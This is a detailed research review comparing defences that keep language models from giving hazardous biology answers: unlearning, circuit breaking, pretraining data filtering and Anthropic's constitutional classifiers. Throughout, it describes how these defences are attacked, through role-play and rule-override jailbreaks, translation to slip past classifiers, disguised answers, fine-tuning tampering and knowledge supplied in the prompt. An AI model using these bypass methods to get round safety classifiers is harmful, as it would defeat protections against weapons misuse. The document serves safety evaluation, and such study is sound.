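ICCU's own filter groups the questions in the forget set by similarity and has a language model write one refusal rule for each group. When a user's question arrives, the filter measures its distance from the groups and lets it through if none is close. Otherwise, a language model uses the rules for the nearest groups to decide whether to refuse. This filter refused at least 96% of WMDP-Bio questions and about 3% of general ones. The same paper compares it with several unlearning methods, and this is the closest to a direct comparison on WMDP since Thaker and colleagues. O³ in the table is an unlearning method designed for requests that arrive one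 after another.

| Safeguard | Qwen3-14B: WMDP-Bio | General knowledge | Llama 3 8B: WMDP-Bio | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | 74.7% | 69.7% | 60.6% |
| RMU | 46.1% | 59.9% | 29.3% | 26.4% |
| NPO | 26.3% | 25.1% | 27.9% | 31.5% |
| O³ | 25.6% | 61.9% | 25.6% | 49.8% |
| ICCU filter | 27.1% | 73.1% | 25.6% | 60.6% |

The filter does much better here, but the comparison was not quite fair. RMU reduced Llama's general knowledge score to chance, whereas in the original study it lowered the score by only one point. This is probably because the experiment applied each method to biology, cybersecurity and chemistry in succession, which suits a filter because it only needs additional rules. RMU's results also vary a great deal between papers. Che and colleagues used it to reduce the WMDP-Bio score to 26%, while *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025), using a subset of 522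 questions, reports 50% for RMU and 30% for its own runtime safeguard. A new method can therefore look good simply because RMU was badly tuned.

ICCU's filter rules also apparently came from the same questions used to test the filter, since the forget set for the biology request contained 1,273 samples, exactly the number of questions in WMDP-Bio. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) had avoided this problem. It also uses a classifier to detect forbidden questions, then corrupts the prompt before it reaches the model, but it trained the classifier on synthetic questions and held out the real ones for testing.

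ICCU's attack tests were easy and covered only filters. Its filter still refused at least 94% of forbidden questions about TOFU's invented authors under two standard jailbreaks, one asking the model to play an unrestricted character and one ordering it to ignore its rules. On the smallest forget set, a classifier modelled on Thaker's blocked every question in English but only 20% when they were translated into Russian, while ICCU's filter blocked 97.5% in English and all of them in Russian.

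### Classifiers trained from written rules

Much stronger evidence on external classifiers comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) aimed to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that reliably extract detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field. They reason that a novice needs help with many steps and can't tell which answers are wrong, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally is of little use.

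Training starts from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry and the forbidden list includes acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes questions in each category, and then harmless and harmful answers to them. The developers create more examples by paraphrasing and translating these and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. They also have a model invent further attacks, and they add a large pool of ordinary harmless conversations. They then fine-tune one language model on this material to judge prompts and another to judge answers.

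The output classifier has to work while the answer is still appearing on the user's screen. It therefore gives a score after every token, and training minimises

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{LM}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{BCE}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid x_{1:t})\big)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the complete answer of $T$ tokens is harmful, $p$ is the classifier's estimate of $y$ after reading the first $t$ tokens, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as $p$ moves away from $y$. The term $L_{\text{LM}}$, weighted by $\lambda$, is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token and helps keep training stable. In use, the system cuts off the answer as soon as $p$ passes a threshold.

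Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to break a first version of their classifiers, offering up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). An automated grader compared the answers they obtained with those from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half as much detail as the unguarded model. The most successful participant got six questions answered in full detail across all their attempts.

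This prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so no company could have sold it. Getting detailed answers to six questions in ten is also a substantial success for an attacker. Sharma and colleagues reply with a simple model, offered only as an illustration, in which each step of a project has a 60% chance of a detailed answer. If a project has ten steps and needs a detailed answer for each, the chance of success is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. But this assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, and the ten questions varied widely in difficulty. Attackers succeeded on the most resistant question in four reports and on the easiest in more than 30.

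To measure how much each safeguard contributed, the researchers reran a tenth of the participants' prompts on different versions of the system. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and a model trained to refuse did so for 14%. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The 16% figure is low because many participants had reworded the questions until they were no longer clearly harmful.

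An improved version used smaller classifiers and a constitution for chemical weapons. In automated tests with jailbreaks absent from its training, the jailbreak success rate fell from 86% to below 5%. The classifiers raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. Human attackers did not test this version. When the researchers trained it on the broader constitution, it wrongly refused 1.74% of traffic.

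Averages over all traffic also understate wrongful refusals for the users most likely to face them. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase for questions about chemistry. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), which compares external classifiers on biosecurity prompts, found a similar problem in biology. A classifier without biomedical pretraining prevented harm as well as the paper's own specialised one, but sharply lowered the guarded model's score on a biology exam. The specialised classifier's detection rate fell to 92% when attackers presented their requests as legitimate research.

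### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) begins with attacks that beat the earlier design. Some scattered a request through harmless text, and others made the model disguise its answer so that a classifier reading only the answer would miss it. Such attacks also make the model less useful. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and 49% under another.

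Their remedy, an exchange classifier, reads the answer together with the prompt. This made the safeguard about 50% more expensive, so they then used a smaller classifier to screen everything and called on the larger one only for suspicious exchanges. In the final version, the first screen is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to activations that the guarded model computes anyway:

$$p_t = \sigma(w^{\top}\psi_t + b)$$

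The vector $\psi_t$ collects the activations from all layers at token $t$, training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. If the probe's score is high enough, as it was for 5.5% of traffic, an external classifier reads the exchange. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe a weight of 0.55. Because the probe depends on the guarded model's activations, this system is no longer purely external.

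In the table, an attack is serious if it got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Costs are relative to the older classifiers, so the last figure is 3.5% of their cost, not of the cost of running Claude.

| System | Attack attempts | Serious attacks found | Production traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
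| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two external classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then external classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The savings are large and the refusal rates are low, but the ranking by robustness is much less certain because there were so few serious attacks. If the final system had been as weak as the two-classifier version, 198,000 attempts would have produced 1.7 serious attacks on average, with a nearly even chance of seeing one or none. Even at the oldest system's rate, that chance would have been about 12%. These estimates treat attempts as independent and attackers as equally skilled, neither of which is quite true. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the guarded model between systems, and changed the questions and payments for at least one system.

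No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. Determined attackers, including experts outside the bounty programme who used automated tools, have defeated earlier versions.

### Why these figures do not compare with fine-tuning results

The 0.5% success rate against Constitutional Classifiers is not directly comparable to the 57% that an RMU model scored after tampering. The 0.5% is the share of prompts that produced a sufficiently detailed harmful answer, and the same prompts succeeded only 16% of the time against a model with no safety training. The 57% is the share of multiple-choice questions that the RMU model answered correctly, and guessing would have given 25%.

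The models also differ. Claude can write a long technical answer, and the classifier has to stop that answer from reaching the user. The removal studies mostly test models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, whose detailed advice might be useless even without a safeguard. Readers cannot infer what Claude knows from a blocked answer, but a low score in the removal studies is evidence about what the model can recall.

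The attackers' budgets also can't be compared, because hours spent writing prompts have no equivalent in fine-tuning steps. An attacker who has the weights can bypass an external classifier without writing prompts or fine-tuning. If the developer hosts the model and sells fine-tuning as a service, the classifier could easily be the stronger safeguard, because a few steps might restore what unlearning had suppressed, while an external classifier would still screen the fine-tuned model's answers. A linear probe might do worse than a separate classifier in that case, since fine-tuning could shift the activations the probe relies on. Neither of the Anthropic papers tests this.

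Sharma and colleagues call unlearning and pretraining filtering "orthogonal" to their method. They tested neither, but they object that unlearning often leaves knowledge behind and that filtering is inflexible. The second objection has some merit, because a developer can rewrite a constitution and retrain a classifier without pretraining the main model again.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to test both an external classifier and a filtered or unlearned model against the same full set of attacks. Several come close, but each lacks something important.

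*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) tested OpenAI's moderation service and an intervention inside the model against the same jailbreaks. The internal method achieved greater safety, especially when the attacker adapted to the defence. However, the moderation service is a general-purpose product, and the comparison did not include a model with knowledge removed. O'Brien and colleagues compared pretraining filtering with circuit breaking, a runtime safeguard that is built into the model's weights.

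*Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) compares its own unlearning method with runtime steering, which alters a model's activations during use. When the cybersecurity questions of WMDP were rewritten as jailbreaks, accuracy rose from 30% to between 33% and 42% with steering, and stayed at or below 25% with unlearning. This is some evidence that a runtime safeguard can be easier to jailbreak, though steering is a weaker and quite different defence from a trained classifier. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) uses another runtime method, which first decides whether a question concerns forgotten material. It recognised 86% of such questions, and 74% when they were wrapped in jailbreak templates.

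*K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports contrary results from tests that planted personal data in models and then questioned them as agents with access to tools. None of 20 published unlearning methods demonstrably removed data held in the weights. Only a method that corrupts the input made the model forget selectively. A safeguard can also remove the planted data from the final answer but leave it visible in a tool's output, and an external classifier that read only the answer would miss it.

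A proper comparison could start from a matched pair of models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, like those of O'Brien and colleagues. The experimenters would apply the best available unlearning method to one copy of the unfiltered model and add an external classifier to another. All the safeguards should be based on the same forget set, and none should be developed using the test questions. They would then adjust the unlearning and the classifier until each reduced accuracy on ordinary biology questions about as much as filtering did, counting a wrongful refusal as a wrong answer.

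The same people and automated prompt searches would test every system for the same number of hours, including with prompts that supply relevant text. In a second round, testers could also fine-tune the models through a hosted service with the classifier still running. In a third, they would receive the weights, so only the filtered and unlearned models would be tested. Graders would compare written answers with those of the unprotected model, and WMDP-Bio would measure recall separately, so that the results could be linked to both bodies of work.

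The main obstacle is model size. Models as small as O'Brien and colleagues' pair may write such poor answers about specialist virology that a grader would find little difference between the protected and unprotected versions, and pretraining a much larger pair would be expensive. A cheaper first attempt could use medicine instead of virology.

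## Pretraining filtering against circuit breaking in the Deep Ignorance experiment

Few groups outside the large AI companies can afford to pretrain the separate models needed to test filtering. O'Brien and colleagues, a team from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, had a computing contract worth $476,000. They trained one model on ordinary data and several on filtered data, applied circuit breaking to copies of the first, then attacked all the models. They released the results in August 2025 and presented them at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026. Other open studies of filtering from the same period used models with fewer than 2 billion parameters.

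### The models

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and the design of Pythia, an older family of open models. Training used 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages. The last 50 billion, a phase called annealing, mixed more web pages with specialised text such as scientific papers (23% of the tokens) and Wikipedia. The researchers included more scientific text than usual because they wanted the unfiltered model to do well on WMDP-Bio, so that a filter would have something to remove.

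Even so, the unfiltered model had less knowledge than most open models of its size. It scored 53% on the full test, while the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 72%. None of the experiment's models had instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. EleutherAI warns that they often repeat text and do not follow instructions, so the experiment relies on structured tests.

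### How the filter chooses documents

The pretraining data held about 410 million documents, so the filter starts with a word search, which takes little compute. To build the word list, the researchers used Llama 3.3 70B, a large open-weight model, to search 15,231 of the WMDP proxy papers for scientific terms that rarely occur in ordinary text. They then used the same model to remove terms that had no bearing on biological risk by themselves. They also removed terms that were too common in general biology, keeping only those with at least 40% of their occurrences in the proxy papers. The final list has 6,178 terms, and the search flags any document that contains two or more of them.

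On a labelled test set, the search caught 98% of the documents with proxy knowledge, but only 44% of the documents it flagged contained any. A random sample of the search terms includes "bioinformatics", "hematopoiesis" and "memory B cells", which are common in harmless medical writing. Terms like these probably explain the false positives. The web pages in the test set were ones the search had already flagged, so the 98% figure doesn't show how many relevant web pages it missed.

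The second stage is ModernBERT, a small language model that the researchers trained to recognise proxy knowledge, using 198,184 documents. About a third of these contained such knowledge. The WMDP papers are all scientific articles, and a classifier trained only on them might miss the same facts in a lecture or an exam. The researchers therefore had a language model rewrite many of the papers in other forms, and added web pages that Llama 3.3 70B had labelled. ModernBERT reads a flagged document in chunks and deletes the document if any chunk scores above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1.

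The researchers mainly tested two filters. The strong filter deleted every document the word search flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the first phase and 9.36% in annealing. The weak filter did the same in the first phase, but in annealing it sent flagged documents to ModernBERT and deleted 4.96% of the documents in that phase. The filters are more alike than their names imply, because both left the same text for the first phase, which was ten elevenths of the training.

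Filtering added very little to the cost. With $P$ parameters and $D$ tokens, the researchers estimate the number of operations needed to train one model as

$$C = 8.32\,P\,D = 8.32 \times (6.86 \times 10^{9}) \times (5.5 \times 10^{11}) \approx 3.14 \times 10^{22}$$

Deep Ignorance uses a factor of 8.32, measured in its own training runs, where the usual estimate uses 6. The figure is higher mainly because the runs computed some activations twice to save memory. Running both stages of the filter over all the data took $2.62 \times 10^{20}$ operations, or 0.83% of the training computation. Slightly more than half of that went on generating synthetic documents to train the classifier, which is done once and would not take more computation for a larger model. The weak filter took only 0.61%, because in the first phase it uses only the word search, which runs on ordinary processors and is not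 counted in the estimate.

### Questions that give away their answers

Always picking the longest option gets 46% of WMDP-Bio right without knowing any biology. To measure the extent of this problem, O'Brien and colleagues gave three larger language models the answer options without the questions. The models scored between 50% and 55%, about the same as the researchers' unfiltered model scored with the questions.

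They made two stricter tests. For the first, they removed the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly, which left 868. For the second, they hid the options. The model sees only the question $q$, and the experimenter calculates how likely the model is to continue with each answer $a$:

$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{1}{|a|}\,\log p(a \mid q)$$

The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Dividing by the length $|a|$ keeps long answers from losing merely because they contain more tokens. For example, if a four-token answer has a log probability of −10 and a twelve-token answer has one of −24, the longer answer wins with −2.0 per token against −2.5. Questions with options such as "all of the above" make no sense in this format, so the researchers removed 197 of them and kept 1,076. The format doesn't resemble a natural exam, but it prevents the model from comparing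 the options.

A model can also score above chance on the first test without reading the questions. Llama 3.3 70B correctly guessed about 696 of the original 1,273 answers from the options alone. Subtracting the 405 removed questions leaves about 291 correct guesses out of 868, or 34%, which is nine points above chance.

Guessing the right option also seems to require some knowledge of biology. On the 405 removed questions, the unfiltered model scored 73% and the model trained with the strong filter scored 49%, a larger drop than on the other 868 questions. Presumably, a model that has read about viruses can tell which option sounds right.

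Deep Ignorance also tested whether the filtered models scored badly because the filter had deleted exam-style text and left them unused to the format. It trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from other subjects. Both gained about two points and the gap between them stayed the same, so unfamiliarity with the format did not explain the low scores.

### Scores before any attack

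The researchers applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model at six layers, both alone and with latent adversarial training (LAT). At each training step, LAT searches for small changes to the activations that bring out the unwanted answers, then trains the model to withstand them. The table gives the scores that EleutherAI published with the models.

| Model | Multiple choice (868 questions) | Hidden options (1,076 questions) | General knowledge |
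|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Circuit breaking | 29.5% | 29.1% | 43.6% |
| Circuit breaking with LAT | 27.4% | 24.4% | 42.7% |

With this many questions, chance alone gives each of the first two scores a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the differences between the two filters mean little. Since guessing yields 25%, a fairer measure of a safeguard is the share of the above-chance score that it removes:

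$$R = \frac{A_{\text{unprotected}} - A_{\text{protected}}}{A_{\text{unprotected}} - 25\%}$$

On multiple choice, $R$ is 50% for the weak filter, 42% for the strong filter, 75% for circuit breaking and 87% for circuit breaking with LAT. When the answer options are hidden, $R$ is 84% for the weak filter and 100% for both the strong filter and circuit breaking with LAT.

O'Brien and colleagues say that filtering did best overall when the options were hidden. It did beat plain circuit breaking, but circuit breaking with LAT scored the same as the strong filter. For a user who simply asks questions, circuit breaking with LAT was therefore at least as good as filtering on both tests, so the case for filtering depends on what happens under attack.

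Every safeguard did little damage to other abilities. The strong filter lowered the general knowledge score by 1.7 points, and the weak filter barely lowered it. The weakly filtered model had a higher average over four general tests than the unfiltered one, but most of the difference came from a seven-point gain on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. LAMBADA scores varied widely across the released models, so filtering probably didn't cause the gain. The four tests also measure little knowledge of immunology or clinical medicine, which a filter that deletes one in twelve documents might harm. The researchers acknowledge that such large deletions could have effects that standard tests miss.

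A developer might not need to remove so many documents. The researchers also trained a model with ModernBERT's threshold raised to 0.5, which removed only 0.94% of the documents in the first phase and 2.02% in annealing. With the answer options hidden, this model scored 29.4%, about three fifths of the way from the unfiltered model's score to chance. On multiple choice, the score fell only to 38.0%.

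### Attacks through prompts and activations

The next table lists the five attacks. The comparison is always between the filtered models and the unfiltered model with circuit breaking.

| Attack | Size | What held up better |
|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | 16 questions with answers | Circuit breaking |
| Optimised text before the question | 20 search steps, fitted to 32 questions | Filtering, on average |
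| Disturbed activations | 64 steps, fitted to 32 questions | Circuit breaking with LAT on multiple choice, filtering with options hidden |
| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia | About 12,000 steps | Filtering |
| Fine-tuning on proxy papers | About 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens | Filtering |

Circuit breaking held up better than filtering when the prompt included solved examples. This may be because circuit breaking disrupts the model's processing of biology, including the examples. A filtered model processes biology normally and can use the examples to work out what kind of answer scores well on the test.

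Filtering resisted attacks with optimized text better than circuit breaking did, as one would expect if circuit breaking hides knowledge that the filtered model never had. But O'Brien and colleagues ran only 20 search steps and did not adapt the attack to circuit breaking the way Łucki and colleagues adapted theirs to RMU. A stronger attack would probably have widened filtering's lead.

The activation attack was surprisingly effective against the filtered models on multiple-choice questions, even though its disturbances could not have supplied the missing facts. The same kind of attack failed when the options were hidden. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the disturbances taught the model general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. That explanation fits with the 34% that Llama 3.3 70B could score by guessing.

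In a side experiment that points the same way, the researchers tried to make filtered models harder to retrain by training them on biology papers they had used a language model to fill with errors. The models' scores on the proxy tests often went up. Since false papers can't teach true facts, the researchers suggest that the models had become more familiar with biological language and so better at exploiting the tests.

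Circuit breaking with LAT also had an advantage over filtering in the activation test because, unlike filtering, it trains the model to resist this kind of disturbance, though mostly at different layers from the ones attacked.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on Wikipedia quickly undid circuit breaking, with or without LAT, but did not change the filtered models' scores. This is the clearest evidence in the experiment that the two safeguards work differently. General encyclopedia articles teach a model very little specialist virology, so the circuit-broken models must have had most of the knowledge they recovered before the fine-tuning began.

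In the adversarial attack, the researchers trained each model on the proxy papers for two full passes, which took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. They attacked each model four times, updating all the weights in two runs and only a small set of added weights in the other two, and averaged the results. Mixing Wikipedia text into the training data did not make the attack stronger.

Circuit breaking failed early, and the circuit-broken models soon returned to the unfiltered model's level. Every model improved, but the filtered models learned more slowly, and O'Brien and colleagues describe them as still noticeably worse than the unfiltered model at the end.

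The starting scores limit how much benefit filtering can have retained after the attack. Before the attack, the filtered models scored 8 to 9 points below the unfiltered model on multiple choice and 10 to 12 points below it with the options hidden. They improved during the attack, so both gaps to the unfiltered model's original score must have narrowed. The gap to the unfiltered model's score after the same attack could be larger, because that model had also gained from the papers.

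The filtered models' improvement is unsurprising, because the attacker gave them the papers that the filter was designed to exclude. O'Brien and colleagues do not expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data, but they hope it will stop attackers who have little data.

### The claim of a tenfold advantage

O'Brien and colleagues claim that filtering beats existing safeguards added after pretraining by more than an order of magnitude. The claim is about how long an attack the models withstand, not how much they know afterward. Earlier safeguards typically failed within several hundred fine-tuning steps, often far fewer, while the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered model after 10,000. That ratio is above ten, and it could be higher because the attack ended before the filtered models had caught up.

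However, comparing steps across studies exaggerates the difference. Deep Ignorance lists ten earlier papers, none of which reports more than 3,000 steps. But two of them used much larger batches, of 64 and 128 examples per step, so their attacks could have covered up to 64,000 examples, counting repeats. The 10,000-step attack in Deep Ignorance used 16 examples per step and so covered 160,000, two and a half times as many. The experiment's own comparison with circuit breaking is much better evidence, because every model in it faced the same attack.

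That comparison covers only one family of safeguards. Deep Ignorance left out TAR, which it considered compute-intensive and delicate, and noted that others had found it weak against fine-tuning and damaging to the model. It also argues that circuit breaking with LAT works in much the same way as TAR. The omission probably matters little, because Rosati and colleagues later also found that TAR failed quickly at ordinary learning rates. The omission of RMU is more interesting, because RMU kept more of its effect than circuit breaking under the worst attack that Che and colleagues tried.

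Untried attacks are a more serious worry. O'Brien and colleagues say they tuned their attacks as well as they could, but that others would probably extract more. Rosati and colleagues may already have done so. At a learning rate of 0.00003, close to the 0.00002 that O'Brien and colleagues used, their attack brought a filtered model to 60% on WMDP-Bio in 126 steps on average. The unfiltered model scores only 53% on the full test without tampering. The filtered model lasted about five times as long as a circuit-broken Llama model at that rate, and more than twenty times as long at 0.00001. These ratios are rough, but they suggest that the "tenfold" figure depends heavily on the attacker's settings.

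The lack of instruction tuning leaves some uncertainty, because a developer would have to train a filtered model further before releasing it as a chatbot, and this could in principle bring back biological knowledge. But training on Wikipedia or on the 98,764 multiple-choice documents restored little of it. It is more uncertain whether a chatbot's long written answers would show the same gap as these tests.

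The experiment used only one model size, so it doesn't show how filtering would work on a much larger model. A larger model learns more from rare mentions, so the documents that a filter misses would matter more, and it might also infer some of the missing facts from general biology. But it would also have more specialist knowledge for filtering to remove than the model tested, which scored only 11 points above chance without filtering when the answer options were hidden. O'Brien and colleagues propose measuring how the effect of filtering changes with model size.

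The filter also had an unusually well-defined target, the papers behind the test questions. A developer worried about real weapons would have to decide what counts as dangerous and could easily miss something. The attacker's data matched the test just as well, but O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not many, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more.

### Anthropic's filtering experiment

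Anthropic published its own filtering experiment in the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They did not compare filtering with any other safeguard.

The researchers first compared several ways of detecting harmful text. They had no labelled documents, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate some by answering WMDP questions for the harmful examples and ordinary science questions for the harmless ones. The best detector was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with instructions describing what to flag, which had an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines the share of harmful documents caught with the share of flagged documents that are harmful, and a perfect score is 1. A much smaller model, fine-tuned for the task, scored 0.94 and used little enough compute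 to scan all the training data.

The researchers then pretrained pairs of models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, drawing the filtered data from a larger pool so that both sets had the same number of examples. The small classifier worked, but adding Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second check slightly raised the model's score on harmful questions. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web documents differ from the synthetic ones used to test the detectors. A filter's accuracy on labelled examples is evidently a poor guide to what the trained model will know, which is another reason to be cautious about the 98% figure in the Deep Ignorance experiment.

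With the small classifier alone, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues report this as a reduction of 33%, using the same measure as $R$ above:

$$R = \frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.33$$

The drop is only 2.9 points, but it is well outside the stated error of 0.4 points on each score. The researchers tried several filtering thresholds and highlighted one that gave a good result, so the figure may make filtering look slightly better than it is. At that threshold, they found no significant loss in general knowledge, ordinary science, code or prose. Results for mathematics varied between thresholds.

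The weak filter in the Deep Ignorance experiment removed 50% of the above-chance score on multiple choice, but Chen and colleagues' figure comes from different questions, models and training data. Their results support the finding that a filter can reduce specialist knowledge without much damage elsewhere. They leave fine-tuning attacks to future work, so their experiment provides no independent evidence that filtered models resist tampering.

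### Why filtering toxic text works less well

Other researchers have filtered pretraining data for toxic or generally harmful text, with less encouraging results. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) includes such a filter in its training method. According to O'Brien and colleagues, some of the filtered models were easier to attack through prompts than unfiltered ones, even after safety training. Maini and colleagues suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behavior to avoid it.

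O'Brien and colleagues examined this by attacking two of those models, both instruction-tuned and with 1.7 billion parameters. One was trained on ordinary data and the other on data with harmful text filtered out. They fine-tuned both for about 1,200 steps on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers, and also attacked them through prompts and activations. GPT-4o graded the answers to 250 other requests on whether the model tried to comply and whether its answer would work.

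The filtered model resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than the ordinary one, and was much more vulnerable to harmful examples placed in the prompt. Circuit breaking protected both models well, almost the reverse of the result for biology.

O'Brien and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing knowledge from propensities. A specialist fact is precise and appears in a small share of documents, so a filter can remove most of its sources. A propensity, such as being abusive or complying with any request, doesn't depend on particular facts. A model can put together an insult from ordinary words and infer what the user wants from a few examples in the prompt, but it couldn't infer from such examples which mutation a particular study had found. On this view, Maini and colleagues may be right that exposure to bad behavior helps a model avoid it, but that reasoning doesn't apply to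 virology.

The explanation is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results, and the two experiments differ in much more than the type of text removed. The toxicity models were a quarter of the size, were instruction-tuned, and were given a different test. O'Brien and colleagues warn against extending the result to large models. A much better test would be to filter facts from one copy of the training data and toxic text from another, then attack both resulting models in the same way.

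If the explanation is right, filtering biology papers does not make a model refuse. The model will still try to answer questions about weapons, and it can use any information the user puts in the prompt.

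## Knowledge supplied in the prompt, and combined safeguards

O'Brien and colleagues directly tested whether a filtered model can use information that the user provides. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions about the abstracts of 1,000 papers from the WMDP-Bio forget set. Each question was meant to have a single correct answer that an expert would know without seeing the abstract, and to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial with it.

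The researchers gave each model the questions with the abstract in the prompt (open-book) and without it (closed-book). The filtered models scored close to chance on the closed-book test but almost matched the unfiltered model on the open-book one. Filtered models with circuit breaking, with or without latent adversarial training (LAT), failed to answer correctly even when the answer was in the prompt.

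In a summary for EleutherAI's website, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a small gap remained between the filtered and unfiltered models because a model performs best when it can use both the abstract and what it learned in training. The unfiltered model may also have been able to answer some of the questions without the abstract.

### Why circuit breaking blocks what filtering lets through

The strong filter removed fewer than one in ten pretraining documents, and the rest were enough to teach the model how to read. To answer an open-book question, the model has to find the relevant sentence in the abstract and match it to one of the options. It can learn to do this from news stories or history articles, and nothing in its training makes it treat an abstract about a virus differently.

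Circuit breaking disrupts the activations that the model computes as it reads, whether the text comes from the user, a pasted paper or a search engine. An open-book prompt also contains text very similar to what the developer used to train this disruption. Circuit breaking therefore disrupts the activations on the abstract in the prompt, and the model answers wrongly because it has to work from them.

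This also means the test was easy for circuit breaking. The abstracts came from the collection of papers that developers normally use as the forget set for this subject. A user might instead supply a lecture transcript, a translation or a paraphrase in everyday words, and the model's activations might not change as much on such text. The questions covered only biothreat proxy knowledge, so they don't show whether a circuit-broken model can still read a paper on a topic such as vaccine storage. The retain set is supposed to protect that ability, but checking this would require an open-book test on ordinary biology.

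The results also don't show how much of the protection depends on using both safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues chart scores for unfiltered models, filtered models, and filtered models with circuit breaking. The circuit-breaking mechanism doesn't require filtering, so it would probably block open-book answers in an unfiltered model too.

### An earlier argument about unlearning

A year before these results, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, had argued that removing knowledge from a model can't stop the model from using it. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, ran no experiments. They define "ununlearning" as putting knowledge that a model has lost, or never had, back into it through the prompt. In their notation,

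$$M(\hat{X}) \approx \hat{M}(\text{prompt} + \hat{X})$$

Here $M$ is the original model, $\hat{M}$ is the model after unlearning, and $\hat{X}$ is the material the developer wanted it to forget. With the right prompt, the unlearned model handles this material about as well as the original did.

The paper illustrates the argument with animals. Suppose a model has learned six features: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. An animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A cat that is big and striped is a tiger, and anything big and striped that gallops is a zebra. The developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly. The model must keep "big" and "striped" because it needs them for zebras, and "cat" because users ask about cats. A user can therefore explain in one sentence that a tiger is a big striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again.

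The argument applies equally to pretraining filtering, because a perfect filter would produce a model that never saw the forbidden text. Shumailov and colleagues point out that no unlearning method can do better than that model, and that even it could learn about tigers from the prompt.

The open-book test confirms only the simplest version of this claim, because the abstract contained the answer and the model just had to find it. The tiger example is more worrying because the user supplies only a short definition and the model works out the rest from what it already knows. But much of the knowledge in WMDP-Bio can't be deduced this way. For example, a model can't work out from general biology which mutations appeared in a particular experiment, however well it reasons. The user has to find the source for such facts, so filtering does make them harder to obtain. It probably offers much less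 protection for ideas that follow from textbook principles.

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need content filtering, which screens a model's queries and responses either inside or outside the model. Circuit breaking is roughly an internal filter, so its success on the open-book test supports their recommendation. But they don't expect content filtering to be reliable, because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context, and an attacker can split a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts. They also consider teaching the model that certain knowledge is off limits. The developer would have to foresee the harmful uses, and a refusal can itself reveal information, such as which of many chemical recipes is dangerous.

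### What a model adds for someone who already has the text

O'Brien and colleagues play down the open-book result in a footnote. They say that if an attacker can give a model a search tool, the model probably offers limited uplift (the extra ability a person gains from using the model), because the attacker could use the search tool directly.

This reply is good for their own test. They had asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer from the abstract, so someone with the abstract hardly needs a model. The reply is much weaker for a task that draws on many documents. Someone without training may not know which of several hundred papers matter, what to search for next, or how to reconcile two papers that disagree. A model that could do this would provide real uplift even if every document were public.

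The experiment can't show whether a filtered model could use scientific papers it found by searching. The researchers trained their models on sequences of 2,048 tokens, which can hold a few abstracts but not a typical paper. The open-book test also always supplied the right passage. Real searches turn up noisy, misleading or contradictory documents, and a model that remembers the subject is more likely to notice that a source is wrong.

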